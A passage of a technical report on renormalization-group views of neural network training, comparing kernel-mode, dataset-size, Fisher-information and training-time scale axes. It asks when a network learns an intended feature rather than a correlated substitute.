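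Another experiment is relevant to goals that apply across many situations. A linear network was trained to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using 14 of the 49 combinations. When trained with SGD, it also translated the other 35 correctly, and its hidden layer had approximately rank 4. When trained with spectral descent, it fitted the 14 just as well but failed on the rest, because it had not learned the structure common to all the formats, which is the coarse part of this task.

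### Early features can fade or persist

In the table for the two-feature example, the weight on the substitute x2 peaks at 0.47 around time 2.3, then fades to 0.07 by time 100. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict similar replacements as the amount of data grows. They predict that a learner drops a simple shortcut for a more complex feature once the better predictions reduce description length by more than the extra complexity adds, and they found the same sequence in neural networks. Their axis is data, which coincides with training time only when the network sees each example once.

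Some features learned early persist through training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which a linear classifier explained most of what a network had learned early in training. In other experiments it describes, networks kept relying on a feature that separated the classes linearly, even when a more complicated feature separated them by a wider margin. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that noisy, finite training steps can erase a network's dependence on its starting weights, whereas smooth gradient descent may preserve it. It also notes that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity, so "simple features first" does not specify a single order.

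### Running the axis backwards

Decimation computes an Ising chain with fewer spins from the full chain, but no comparable rule recovers an earlier stage of training from the final weights. Although researchers can save checkpoints during training, training produces these by adding information, so comparing them does not involve coarse-graining.

Training has no built-in rescaling step either. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) criticize earlier work linking renormalization to Bayesian inference for lacking this step. Howard and colleagues do rescale a network's outputs in one solvable case, to keep the theory in the same form, but they do not derive exponents for the features of a task.

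Without rescaling, everything the network has learned shrinks to zero as we trace training back to its start, whether it is the intended goal, the substitute or something unrelated. All of it would count as irrelevant, so the label would not distinguish objectives from anything else the network learned. The weight on x2 grows at first before shrinking to zero, and someone comparing two saved copies of the network could mistake that temporary growth for relevance.

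One possible remedy is to halve the elapsed time at each step and measure the difference relative to the sum. In the two-feature example, this ratio, L₋/L₊, falls from 0.86 at time 100 to 0.02 at time 1, then levels off at 1/99, the ratio of the eigenvalues. By this measure, the difference between the goals is marginal at the coarse end, where it stays small but nonzero. With whitened inputs, the ratio would be 1 throughout training.

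## Kernel modes, with dataset size setting the cutoff

With a fixed kernel, training time acts as a cutoff that moves down the list of kernel modes. The list itself can also serve as the scale axis. Jefferson and colleagues, who coarse-grain the Gaussian processes that describe very wide networks, rank the modes by eigenvalue and average them out, starting with the smallest. Their scale runs from the full distribution of functions computed by a collection of trained networks, at the fine end, to only the modes that can be learned from the available data, at the coarse end. Coarser therefore means fewer modes, whereas in Bayesian schemes it means less data. Researchers have worked out relevance more explicitly on this axis than on any other, although the main papers are not independent, since they share an author, the physicist Zohar Ringel.

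### How much of each mode the data can teach

When wide networks train with a little random noise, each mode settles into a balance between two costs. Let f be the network's coefficient on a mode with eigenvalue η, and y the target's coefficient. In untrained networks f varies around zero with variance η, so a large f costs f²/2η. Missing the target on P training examples costs P(f − y)²/2σ². Here σ² is the ridge parameter, which sets how much misfit the model tolerates. It equals the variance of the noise that the model assumes in its training labels. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the average coefficient,

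f = y · η/(η + σ²/P).

This fraction is how much of the mode the network learns, and it equals one half when the eigenvalue is σ²/P. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, describe the result as a filter that keeps the target's modes with eigenvalues well above σ²/P and discards those well below it. The formula is accurate when the typical loss is small compared with the ridge.

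The same two costs give the variance of f from one trained network to another, which is 1/(1/η + P/σ²). In the two-feature example, with σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Examples P | σ²/P | Learned fraction of the sum, L₊ | Average L₋ | Standard deviation of L₋ between networks | Networks with L₋ below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 21% |
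| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.1% |

With 10 examples, the average network learns 95% of what the two features share and 17% of what separates them. But individual networks vary widely, and nearly half of them favor the substitute when the features conflict. "Discarding" a mode means that its coefficient is determined by chance rather than by the data. The true spread is somewhat wider than the table shows, because this approximation ignores random variation in which examples end up in the training set, as Ringel and colleagues point out.

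### Removing the modes that the data cannot teach

If the modes never affected one another, removing one would change nothing about the rest. With a finite number of examples they do interact, because one mode can partly mimic another on a limited set of inputs. Jefferson and colleagues average over all the training sets that could have been drawn, then remove modes a few at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose that the eigenvalues removed in each step add up to much less than the current ridge, and that the modes' values over the data are roughly Gaussian. The only effect on the remaining modes is then

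σ² → σ² + (sum of the removed eigenvalues).

A removed mode adds an unpredictable amount to every output, which acts as extra label noise for the remaining modes. It is natural to stop removing modes at the first learnable one, whose eigenvalue is about σ²/P, where σ² is the updated ridge.

In the two-feature example with 10 examples, the difference mode has an eigenvalue of 0.02, below the threshold of 0.1. Removing it raises the ridge from 1 to 1.02 and lowers L₊ from 0.952 to 0.951. The coarse model is almost perfect on the training distribution. However, 0.02 is the variance the mode contributes on training inputs before the network has seen any data. On inputs where x2 = −x1, the same random coefficient contributes a variance of 2, twice the variance of the target. The renormalized ridge accounts for the discarded mode only on inputs like those in training.

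Greenspan and colleagues describe this kind of truncation as a loss of resolution, in which inputs that the kernel places close together become indistinguishable. Without the difference mode, the model gives the same output for the conflicting input (1, −1) as for (0, 0).

The correction to the ridge is much larger when there are many small modes. For many real datasets, the eigenvalue of the k-th mode falls roughly as k^(−1−α), with α > 0. Even if the original ridge is zero, the modes beyond rank k supply a ridge of about k^(−α)/α. Jefferson and colleagues use a rough argument to show that the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to the number of examples, P, and that the loss falls as P^(−α). With a fixed ridge and a target whose squared coefficients follow the same power law, the loss falls more slowly, as P^(−α/(1+α)).

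Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory already contained an effective ridge, κ. Ringel and colleagues rederive it and compare their result with the older formula. In the older formula, every mode adds its remaining variance to the ridge, and for an unlearnable mode this is almost exactly its eigenvalue. Stopping the flow at the threshold and applying the older formula to what is left gives the same final answer. In the Gaussian case, then, renormalization shows more clearly where the ridge comes from but gives no new predictions.

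### When a removed mode leaves a trace

New predictions appear when the modes are not Gaussian. Inputs with many independent components tend to give nearly Gaussian modes, because each mode is a sum of many small contributions. With few components, knowing one mode's value can reveal another's. Jefferson and colleagues find that in that case, removing a mode produces a ridge that depends on the input. If the removed mode tends to be large wherever a remaining mode is large, the model becomes less certain there than elsewhere.

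They tested this with a single Gaussian input x and a kernel with two modes, x and x² − 1. The target, x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts that the model will learn nothing on average. But small samples contain mostly moderate values of x, where the target resembles a simpler function that does correlate with x. Integrating out the x² − 1 mode produces a weighting that captures this. In simulations with 100 examples per dataset, the average prediction moved away from zero, as the renormalized theory predicts, and stayed near zero when they switched the x² − 1 mode off.

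The effect was tiny. Their formula gives a coefficient on x of at most 0.03 in magnitude, while the target's typical magnitude is about 11. They had to keep the effect small for the approximation to hold. Still, a mode the network cannot learn can bias one it does learn, so an analyst who discards the fine modes has to check whether they bias the coarse ones.

### Adding the rescaling step

Jefferson and colleagues' flow removes modes without rescaling what remains, so it has no exponents and cannot be used to classify anything as relevant. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the rescaling step for power-law spectra. They assume that eigenvalues fall as k^(−1−α) and the target's squared coefficients as k^(−1−β). The amount of data enters through a single coupling, r = P/σ², and the learned fraction of a mode is rη/(1 + rη).

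Suppose that the list of modes ends at rank Λ. To coarsen by a factor b, they remove every mode beyond rank Λ/b and then multiply the remaining ranks by b, so that the list again ends at Λ. The mode that now has rank k used to have rank k/b, so its eigenvalue is b^(1+α) times larger than the power law assigns to rank k. Restoring the original spectrum moves this factor into the data coupling:

r′ = b^(1+α) r.

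The data coupling is relevant, with exponent 1 + α. Only r = 0 is unchanged by the renormalization flow, so the fixed point is a random, infinitely wide network with no data and no interactions.

The flow should stop when it reaches the learnable modes. Setting rη = 1 gives their rank,

k_P = (P/σ²)^(1/(1+α)).

With α = 0.2 and unit noise, 1,000 examples give k_P ≈ 316. The threshold is gradual, so a mode at half this rank is about 70% learned and one at twice this rank about 30%. (Peraza Coppola and colleagues reverse the condition for learnable modes in the sentence after their formula for the learned fraction. According to the formula and the rest of the paper, modes with large eigenvalues are learnable.)

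The figure of 316 also leaves out the noise from the unlearnable modes, because the calculation assumes a ridge strong enough that the choice of training examples doesn't matter. If the power law continued forever, the modes beyond the threshold would add almost 2 to a ridge of 1. With this larger ridge, the formula for k_P gives only about 130 learnable modes. The correction doesn't change the exponents, but it affects any estimate of which modes can be learned from a real dataset.

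On this account, the scale axis is the rank of the modes, and dataset size is a relevant coupling whose starting value sets where the flow stops. This fits Greenspan and colleagues' view that dataset size selects a flow but is not a direction of coarse-graining.

### Why the quartic interaction has a range of exponents

So far each mode learns independently. To include departures from the Gaussian description, Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a term proportional to the fourth power of the misfit between output and target. It can represent finite width or a change to the loss function. Under assumptions about how the modes overlap, it becomes

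PU [Σ (f_k − y_k)²]²,

where U is the quartic coupling and the sum runs over modes.

When the ranks are multiplied by b, the squared misfits scale like the target's squared coefficients, as b^(1+β), and the sum contributes a factor 1/b. Each bracket therefore grows as b^β, and the whole term as b^(2β). This scaling assumes that the misfit varies smoothly with rank, as its average does. Random fluctuations do not, because they are independent from one mode to the next. Ranks are whole numbers, so after relabelling they are b apart. A smooth average can be interpolated between them, but a fluctuation that links a mode only to itself cannot, so its contribution loses a factor of b.

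The same coupling thus scales with exponent 2β in some corrections and 2β − 1 in others. Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace the single exponent with a scaling interval, [2β − 1, 2β]. They call an interaction strictly relevant if the whole interval is above zero and strictly irrelevant if it is entirely below zero. The case they treat most fully is β = 1 + α. There, α = 0.2 gives an interval from 1.4 to 2.4, so the quartic term is strictly relevant.

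Their experiments use β = 0.3, which gives an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. Their rule classifies this as neither relevant nor irrelevant. The flow equations resolve the ambiguity because they also account for the size of the fluctuations, which changes by a factor of b^0.9 under this rescaling. The contribution that seemed to shrink as b^(−0.4) therefore grows as b^0.5. A scaling interval can mislead unless one also tracks how the rescaling changes the fluctuations.

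### Why more data makes networks alike

A relevant coupling grows as long as the flow continues. With more data, more modes are learnable and the flow stops sooner, so an interaction of a given strength at the fine end grows less. Peraza Coppola and colleagues conclude that a perturbation relevant toward the coarse end fades as the dataset grows. If two networks share a kernel and a target but differ at small P because of their quartic couplings, both will approach the same Gaussian process at large P, which is a form of universality.

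Their formulas also show how slowly the difference fades. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the average misfit contributes a loss that falls as P^(−0.25), and random variation between networks contributes one that falls as P^(−0.17). The slowest correction from the quartic term falls as P^(−0.33). As a share of the total loss, it therefore shrinks only as P^(−1/6):

| Examples, with unit noise | Learnable modes k_P | Slowest quartic correction as a share of the loss, relative to 100 examples |
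|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 2,154 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.22 |

Reducing the correction tenfold takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections may be significant for any realistic dataset.

The experiments tested part of this theory on linear networks trained on 1,000 synthetic examples with a quartic term of strength U = 0.05. Training ran for 50 million small, noisy steps so that the distribution of outputs could settle. The renormalized theory predicted the average misfit in each mode more accurately than both the plain Gaussian theory and a first-order correction to it. Its remaining errors were largest near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes.

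In another test they halved the dataset to 500 examples. With the other settings unchanged, the misfit per mode rose. When they adjusted the noise and the quartic coupling to put the smaller system on the same flow as the larger one, the misfit matched in the modes both systems had. This is good evidence that the flow relates networks trained on different amounts of data, at least in this simple setting.

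The evidence for universality is weaker. The curves that converge at large P come from solving the flow equations, not from training networks on ever larger datasets. The only natural data are CIFAR-10 images, used to check that the eigenvalues follow a power law and that the modes overlap as assumed. The theory also predicts identical errors on training and test data, so it can't yet describe ordinary overfitting, let alone a goal that fails under new conditions.

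### An objective in a low-eigenvalue mode

The exponents describe couplings that affect the whole spectrum, such as r and U. The difference between two goals in the two-feature example is a single mode. Each relabelling multiplies its rank by b until the rank passes the cutoff and the mode disappears. The mode has no scaling exponent of its own, so we can't call it relevant or irrelevant in the strict sense, and can only say whether there is enough data to keep it.

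The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the substitute and the intended feature. The difference mode has eigenvalue 1 − ρ, and a network has learned half of it after σ²/(1 − ρ) examples, where σ² is the noise variance. When σ² = 1, that is 50 examples for a correlation of 0.98, 500 for 0.998 and 5,000 for 0.9998.

For a safety researcher, the universality result is partly reassuring. If the labels follow the intended feature and the substitute sometimes departs from it, more data will eventually push L₋ toward 1, however the network behaves at small P. But a tail of modes always remains unlearned, and two networks that agree closely on the modes above the threshold can still differ at random on those below it. If the features coincide perfectly in training, the difference mode has eigenvalue zero and no amount of such data will change L₋, which still averages zero across networks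 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, as it did before training.

### When training changes the kernel

All of this assumes that the modes and their ranks stay fixed during training. Peraza Coppola and colleagues expect the quartic term to capture the first effects of feature learning, but they identify targets for which the theory fails. When β is negative, the target has so much weight in fine modes that the sum of its squared coefficients diverges. The exponent 2β is then negative, so the interaction shrinks toward the coarse end and matters more as data accumulate, and the Gaussian process is no longer a stable description at large P. They note that this agrees with work on two-layer linear networks, where feature learning changed how quickly the loss fell during training for the same kind of target.

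Feature learning can also move a mode across the threshold, as the cubic feature in Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's networks suggests. If training raised the eigenvalue of the difference mode from 0.02 to 0.2, a network would need 5 examples instead of 50 to learn half of it.

Recomputing the kernel after training shows which modes now lead. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) does this with the empirical neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, this kernel multiplies the output's sensitivity to each parameter on one input by its sensitivity on the other, then sums over the parameters. On a dataset of N inputs, each mode is a list of N numbers. Lin hypothesizes that the leading modes match features the network has learned, even when training is far from lazy.

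In a one-hidden-layer network trained on addition modulo 29, the spectrum had two blocks of 56 modes, each followed by a sharp drop. The first block matched waves in each input number separately, and the second matched waves in their sum and difference, which the network needs for the answer. Its overlap with the sum waves was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random directions. The first block was present before training. The second barely overlapped with the sum waves at first, and its alignment with them rose fastest around the onset of grokking, so the features that matter for the answer took their place in the ranking during training.

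A small transformer trained on the same task gave similar results. The kernels of its layers differed in size by orders of magnitude, so the largest dominated the combined spectrum and Lin had to analyse each layer separately. A feature's rank therefore depends on which parameters the analyst includes, which complicates using rank as a scale.

Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 short passages from simple stories. For 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word was a noun or a plural, Lin compared the best of the leading kernel modes with the best principal component of the activations. The kernel mode did better on 13. For plurals, it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one with probability 0.80, against 0.72 for the principal component. Greenspan and colleagues have asked whether kernel features could capture structure that sparse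 autoencoders miss. Lin did not compare the two because the dataset was too small to train an autoencoder. Lin stresses that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed a kernel mode to see whether the model's behaviour changed too.

Finding an objective this way would be harder than finding nouns. A two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights and learns the two-feature task perfectly could have learned either x1 or x2. If it has learned x1, its tangent kernel is 2x1x1′ + x2x2′, and the leading mode on the training distribution is roughly 2x1 + x2. If it has learned x2, the leading mode is roughly x1 + 2x2. These two modes have a correlation of 0.998 on ordinary inputs, so an analyst could hardly tell the networks apart. But the modes have opposite signs when x2 = −x1. Lin's method can extend a mode to inputs outside the original dataset, so it could reveal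 the difference if the analyst already has inputs on which the two features conflict.

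## Dataset size as accumulated evidence

In the kernel-mode scheme, the amount of data sets where the renormalization flow stops. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (Berman and Klinger, 2022) instead makes data the scale axis, by showing that learning from more examples by Bayes' rule amounts to a renormalization flow run backwards. Less data therefore means a coarser scale. The coarse end is what the learner believes before seeing any examples, and the fine end is the distribution that generated them.

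### Discarding data as diffusion

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible setting of the parameters a probability. For each example, the learner multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability that setting gave the example. Normalizing the results gives the posterior. The learner predicts the next example by averaging the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

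In Berman and Klinger's simplest case, readings of a quantity scatter around an unknown mean with variance σ². With a very broad prior, the posterior for the mean after n readings is a Gaussian with variance σ²/n, or σ²τ where τ = 1/n. Discarding readings increases τ, so the posterior diffuses like a drop of ink in still water, with τ in place of time. The prediction for the next reading has variance σ²(1 + τ), which is 1.01σ² after 100 readings and 2σ² after one.

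Exact renormalization follows the whole probability distribution of a physical system as the cutoff changes, instead of a few couplings. The physicist Joseph Polchinski's version of it is also a diffusion equation, with an added drift. Berman and Klinger match the two processes part by part:

| Exact renormalization | Bayesian inference in reverse |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the cutoff scale | 1/n |
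| Kernel that sets how fast each mode blurs | Inverse of the Fisher information |
| Choice of scheme | Order in which the examples arrive |
| Finest theory | Distribution that generated the data |
| Coarse end of the flow | Prior |

The renormalization scheme corresponds to the order of the readings because changing the order can change the estimate after ten readings but not the estimate after all of them.

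"Inverse" has a limited meaning here because diffusion destroys information. The learner cannot recover the fine description from the coarse one alone and has to look at the data again.

The diffusion formula is also an approximation for large n. Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, acknowledge that it gives the true posterior only when τ is small, and they extend it to all values to give the flow a coarse end. The equivalence is therefore weakest near the untrained network. The equivalence also assumes that a single parameter setting is correct, but a neural network has many equivalent settings because swapping hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change its output.

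### Fisher information as a scale

Fisher information determines how many examples it takes to tell two models apart. If a direction in parameter space has Fisher information F per example, then two models a distance s apart along that direction differ by s√(nF) standard deviations after n examples.

In the two-feature example with unit noise, the Fisher information is 1.98 along the sum direction and 0.02 along the difference direction. The intended feature x1 has weights (1, 0), and the equal mix of x1 and x2 has weights (0.5, 0.5). They lie 0.71 apart along the difference direction, so n examples separate them by 0.1√n standard deviations, and reaching two standard deviations takes 400 examples. The equal mix is just as far from a model that always predicts zero, but along the sum direction, so about 4 examples give the same separation.

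The width of the posterior could supply the rescaling step that Peraza Coppola and colleagues found missing, since it measures how finely the data can resolve a parameter. But in units of that width, cutting the dataset by a factor b divides every separation by √b, so every direction with nonzero Fisher information has the same scaling exponent, −1/2. Fisher information determines how soon a difference becomes undetectable as data are removed, but it doesn't make one direction relevant and another irrelevant. The difference between two goals becomes undetectable early because it is already small with the full dataset.

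### Pruning an autoencoder

Howard and colleagues adapted their procedure for undoing training from an earlier form of Bayesian renormalization. In that version, Berman, Klinger and Stapleton remove every parameter whose Fisher information falls below the cutoff, instead of redrawing it at random. They justify this by comparing two models that differ only in low-information parameters to two physical theories that differ only at energies no experiment can reach.

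They tested this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed the 784 pixels of each MNIST handwritten digit into 20 numbers. The compressing half had 15,680 weights with an average Fisher information of 0.7148. After training, they pruned only this half, using cutoffs from 0 to 2.375. For comparison, they also removed equal numbers of weights at random or smallest first.

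The Fisher values had a large gap near 0.1. Until pruning reached that gap, the loss hardly changed, and pruning by Fisher information gave the lowest loss of the three methods. The network still worked well with more than half of the weights gone. Shortly beyond the gap, pruning by Fisher information gave a higher loss than pruning by size. Berman and colleagues expected this, because the procedure had begun to remove weights that matter.

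That explains why the loss rose, but not why pruning by size did better with the same number of weights removed. Pruning by size probably did better because Fisher information measures the effect of a small change, while pruning moves a weight all the way to zero. If the weights act independently, removing one raises the loss by about half its Fisher information times the square of its value. Removing a weight of 0.1 with Fisher information 2 then raises the loss by 0.01, while removing a weight of 1 with Fisher information 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The procedure also evaluates each weight separately, a weakness it shares with the later version.

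Some weights probably have low Fisher information because the dataset doesn't test what they do. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, and a weight attached to a pixel that is always black cannot affect the output. Its Fisher information on MNIST is zero, but it would matter for a digit drawn in the corner. Deleting it could change how the network handles such digits without changing the loss measured on MNIST. Similarly, if a dataset contains no cases where two goals conflict, deleting parameters that only matter in those cases could change the network's behaviour without affecting the measured loss.

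### Sloppy models

Researchers who study models with many parameters had already called low-information directions "sloppy" and high-information ones "stiff". *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) connects sloppiness to renormalization with two examples, the Ising model and a model of hopping particles. Both become sloppy only when the experimenter loses microscopic detail, either by seeing only some of the lattice sites or by looking only after several time steps. In the Ising model, the Fisher information about temperature and magnetic field barely falls as the observations get coarser, while the information about other parameter combinations shrinks at every step.

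In these models, coarse-graining produces sloppiness. Bayesian renormalization instead uses sloppiness as the rule for what to remove. Discarding independent examples cannot produce sloppiness, because it reduces the information about every direction by the same factor. In the two-feature example, the ratio of information about the two directions is 99 to 1 at any dataset size.

Blurring the observations does change the ratio. Suppose the analyst adds independent noise of variance 0.1 to each recorded feature but leaves the labels alone. The sum direction keeps about 90% of its information, while the difference direction keeps about 16%, so separating x1 from the equal mix takes roughly 2,500 examples instead of 400. This is closer to what renormalization does in the Ising model, and it suggests that a better test for networks would be to coarsen the observations and see which information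 survives. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) supports this approach. It finds that relevant and irrelevant directions lose information differently, however one chooses the parameters, and that the difference is visible even without an explicit flow of couplings.

A sloppy spectrum does not by itself mean that renormalization applies. According to *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), many systems that are not renormalizable are also sloppy. They lack the self-similarity that lets a physicist describe each coarser version with the same kind of model and new parameter values. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) adds that a renormalization flow does not necessarily follow the sloppiest parameter combinations, so removing the sloppiest directions one after another can lead to a different model than renormalization would.

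In Berman and Klinger's own definition for inference, a model is "renormalizable" if correlations among a limited number of variables determine all the higher-order ones. Gaussian models qualify because pairwise correlations are enough. Greenspan and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a network generated recognizable MNIST digits from correlations among at most three variables. They take this as a sign that MNIST is roughly renormalizable in this sense. However, generating recognizable digits is a weak test of whether low-order correlations capture objectives. A goal that depended on the parity of ten random inputs would appear only in a correlation among all ten inputs and the label, so correlations among at most three variables would contain no information about it.

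### Which end of the data axis is coarse

In the two-feature example, a Fisher cutoff and the kernel-mode scheme keep the same directions. With unit noise, the Fisher information of each direction equals its kernel eigenvalue. The threshold for a learnable mode, an eigenvalue of 1/P for P examples, is therefore also where the data start to outweigh the prior along that direction.

The conflict arises when the Bayesian flow continues until no data remain. Jefferson and colleagues point out that its coarse end is then a random network, so the flow consistently preserves the least learnable part. Removing the data hardly changes the distribution of an unlearnable mode. In the two-feature example, going from 10 examples to none lowers the average of L₊ from 0.95 to 0 and raises its standard deviation across networks from 0.31 to 1.41. The average of L₋ falls only from 0.17 to 0, and its standard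 deviation rises only from 1.29 to 1.41.

At any given dataset size, the two approaches can identify the same directions as determined by the data and the same directions as left to chance. Jefferson and colleagues end with the part that the data determine, whereas the full Bayesian flow ends where chance determines everything. Greenspan and colleagues see the schemes as complementary and think it natural to put large datasets at the fine end, because more observations let physicists distinguish between more detailed theories.

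A Fisher cutoff at a fixed dataset size seems more helpful than the full renormalization flow for inspecting a trained network, provided that the analyst computes the Fisher information both on ordinary inputs and on inputs where the goals would lead to different behavior.

### Fit and simplicity

The Gaussian posterior behind these results requires some Fisher information in every direction. Neural networks violate this requirement, because many changes to their parameters leave the function exactly the same. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models. It assigns each solution a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total weight that the prior and the data give to the parameter settings around it. For n examples, the free energy is approximately

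n × loss + c log n,

and the learner prefers the solution with the lower value. The loss is the average of minus the log probability that the solution gives to each training example. The learning coefficient c measures complexity. (Watanabe writes it as λ, a common symbol for eigenvalues.)

The logarithm comes from counting parameter settings. The share of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^c. With n examples, we can detect loss differences of about 1/n, so a share of about n^(−c) still fits the data. Minus the logarithm of that share is c log n. A simple solution has a small c because many nearby settings do equally well.

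In an ordinary regression, c is half the number of parameters. In the two-feature example, a model that must weight both features equally has c = 1/2. A model with separate weights has c = 1 and a loss 0.005 lower. The second model is preferred when 0.005n exceeds 0.5 log n, at about 650 examples, although constants the formula leaves out could shift a number this small considerably.

For a larger case, suppose that one solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a learning coefficient higher by 5:

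| Examples n | Advantage in fit, 0.001n | Penalty for complexity, 5 log n | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | Simpler, by 33.5 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 42.6 | Simpler, by 37.6 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | Better-fitting, by 42.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 69.1 | Better-fitting, by 931 |

The preference for the simpler solution grows until the dataset reaches 5,000 examples, then shrinks, and above about 54,500 examples the better-fitting solution is preferred. If the simpler solution follows a substitute goal, a researcher who compared 1,000 examples with 5,000 would see more data strengthen the preference for the wrong goal, although much more data would eventually reverse it.

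The free energy can also be interpreted in terms of relevance. This interpretation is the report's own and uses the opposite direction from Berman and Klinger's. Suppose we merge examples into batches and treat larger batches as coarser. A batch of b examples multiplies the difference in loss by b, so this difference is relevant, with exponent 1. The complexity term grows only logarithmically, so it is marginal. In Berman and Klinger's direction, toward less data, the difference in loss has exponent −1 and is irrelevant.

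If two objectives have equal training loss, more data from the same distribution will not separate them by fit. Only the complexity term can then favour one of them. The log-odds for the simpler objective grow slowly, as log n, but can still be large. If the two objectives differ by 5 in c, the odds are n⁵ to 1, or 10¹⁵ to 1 at 1,000 examples. An ideal Bayesian learner would almost certainly adopt the simpler objective, whether or not it was the intended one. Ordinary training does not sample from the posterior, so its preference could be weaker or different.

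Complexity doesn't always distinguish between solutions that fit the data equally well. If x1 and x2 always coincide in training, the solutions that follow x1 and x2 lie on one line of equally good solutions with the same c, and the choice between them depends only on the prior.

The outcome also depends on whether the number of distinguishing examples grows with the dataset. If they make up a fixed fraction of it, their evidence grows in proportion to n. If their number is fixed, as in experiments with a fixed number of altered documents, their evidence stays constant while the complexity term keeps growing. For example, 100 examples that each add 0.5 to the log odds for the intended goal contribute 50 in total. A substitute whose c is lower by 5 becomes favoured once the dataset exceeds about 22,000 examples. Repeating the same examples adds no real evidence, and Howard and colleagues warn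 that several passes over a finite dataset can pull a model away from the true one.

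## Checking that a proposed axis is a valid coarse-graining

Many procedures turn a network into a series of simpler descriptions, but we can call a coupling relevant or irrelevant only if the procedure is a coarse-graining. We can draw five checks from the Ising chain: each step removes information, a rule rescales what remains, neighbors stay close together, the flow has a fixed point, and the discarded details have a limited effect on the observable.

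### What passing and failing look like

The simplest check that a step removes information is whether the coarse description can be computed from the fine one but not the reverse. Yasuda and Bischoff (2026), in *A Renormalization-Group Hierarchy of Stochastic Effective Dynamics Learned through Path Integrals*, do this for fluid simulations. They split the fluid's state into waves, multiply each wave by exp(−αλk²), where k is its number of ripples across the domain, and add random noise. Here λ sets how coarse the result is and α is a constant. When αλ = 0.01, a wave with one ripple keeps 99% of its height, one with 10 ripples keeps 37%, and one with 30 keeps about 0.01%. Two steps in a row have the same effect as one larger step.

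The noise is needed because without it one could recover the original by dividing each wave by its factor. *Predictor-Driven Diffusion for Spatiotemporal Generation* (2026) adds that the noise preserves the statistical effect of the removed details on the large-scale ones, which plain smoothing loses. A narrow network trained from scratch is not a valid coarse-graining of a wide one, because nobody can compute it from the wide one.

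Yasuda and Bischoff omit the rescaling step, which they consider necessary only for studying fixed points and exponents. Without it, their distribution becomes increasingly Gaussian as λ grows. In neural networks, without a rescaling rule, everything learned fades together as we trace training backwards. A poor rule can also predetermine the result. For example, measuring differences in units of the posterior's width gives every direction the same exponent.

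A choice of which parts of a system count as near each other fails when coarse-graining makes distant parts interact strongly. Greenspan and colleagues warn that if an analyst misjudges which parts of a network are close, the resulting descriptions will be cryptic, with everything affecting everything else. Dropping the long-range interactions makes the description manageable, but the simplified version may no longer reproduce the observable.

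The flow also needs a fixed point, or at least a justified place to stop. The blog Fruit of Preterition proposes finding a stopping place with a random walk between inputs, where steps are more likely between inputs that the neural tangent kernel couples strongly. Groups of inputs that the walk rarely leaves become the coarse variables. Each group contributes one eigenvalue close to 1 to the walk's transition matrix, so a gap after the first five eigenvalues would mean five groups. If there is no gap, there is no natural place to stop, and the proposal does not yet have a counterpart to a fixed point.

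The last check is separation of scales. Greenspan and colleagues think that a probabilistic bound on the effect of the discarded details is reasonably achievable and that a strict bound would be better.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) offers a related test. A coarse level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. When a computer runs c = a + b, for example, the result depends on a and b but not on the details of individual electrons. Closure is not enough for our purpose, though. In the two-feature example with a fixed kernel, the sum of the features evolves independently of their difference, so it passes the test perfectly, but it contains no information about L₋, the observable for the learned objective.

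### The candidate axes compared

The table applies the checks to the results derived above for each axis:

| Axis and coarser direction | Removes information? | Rescaling rule | What "near" means | End of the flow | Bound on discarded details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, toward the output | Yes, about the input | Divide by the kernel, in random networks | Adjacent layers | Output layer | None for trained networks |
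| Width, toward fewer neurons | Only when pruning one network | Width-dependent training rules such as μP | Nothing built in | No fixed point at the narrow end | For every input, in an idealized model |
| Training time, toward earlier steps | Yes, but no rule computes the earlier network | Halve the elapsed time, with a fixed kernel | Nothing established | Untrained network | None |
| Dataset size, toward fewer examples | Yes | Posterior width, which gives all directions one exponent | Models that are hard to tell apart | Prior | None |
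| Kernel rank, toward fewer modes | Yes | Relabel the ranks, for power-law spectra | Similar inputs, but not similar ranks | Last learnable mode | On average, for inputs like those in training |
| Fisher information, toward fewer parameter directions | Yes | Same as for dataset size | Models with similar predictions | Chosen cutoff | For small changes, on the data measured |

Kernel rank comes closest to passing because it has an explicit rescaling rule and the data determine its stopping point. But its quartic interaction couples all pairs of modes with equal strength, whatever their ranks. This is one reason to be careful with its exponents, which can be scaling intervals instead of single numbers.

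### Are width and dataset size scales or settings?

Greenspan and colleagues would remove the width and dataset size rows from this table because they regard both as control parameters rather than directions of coarse-graining.

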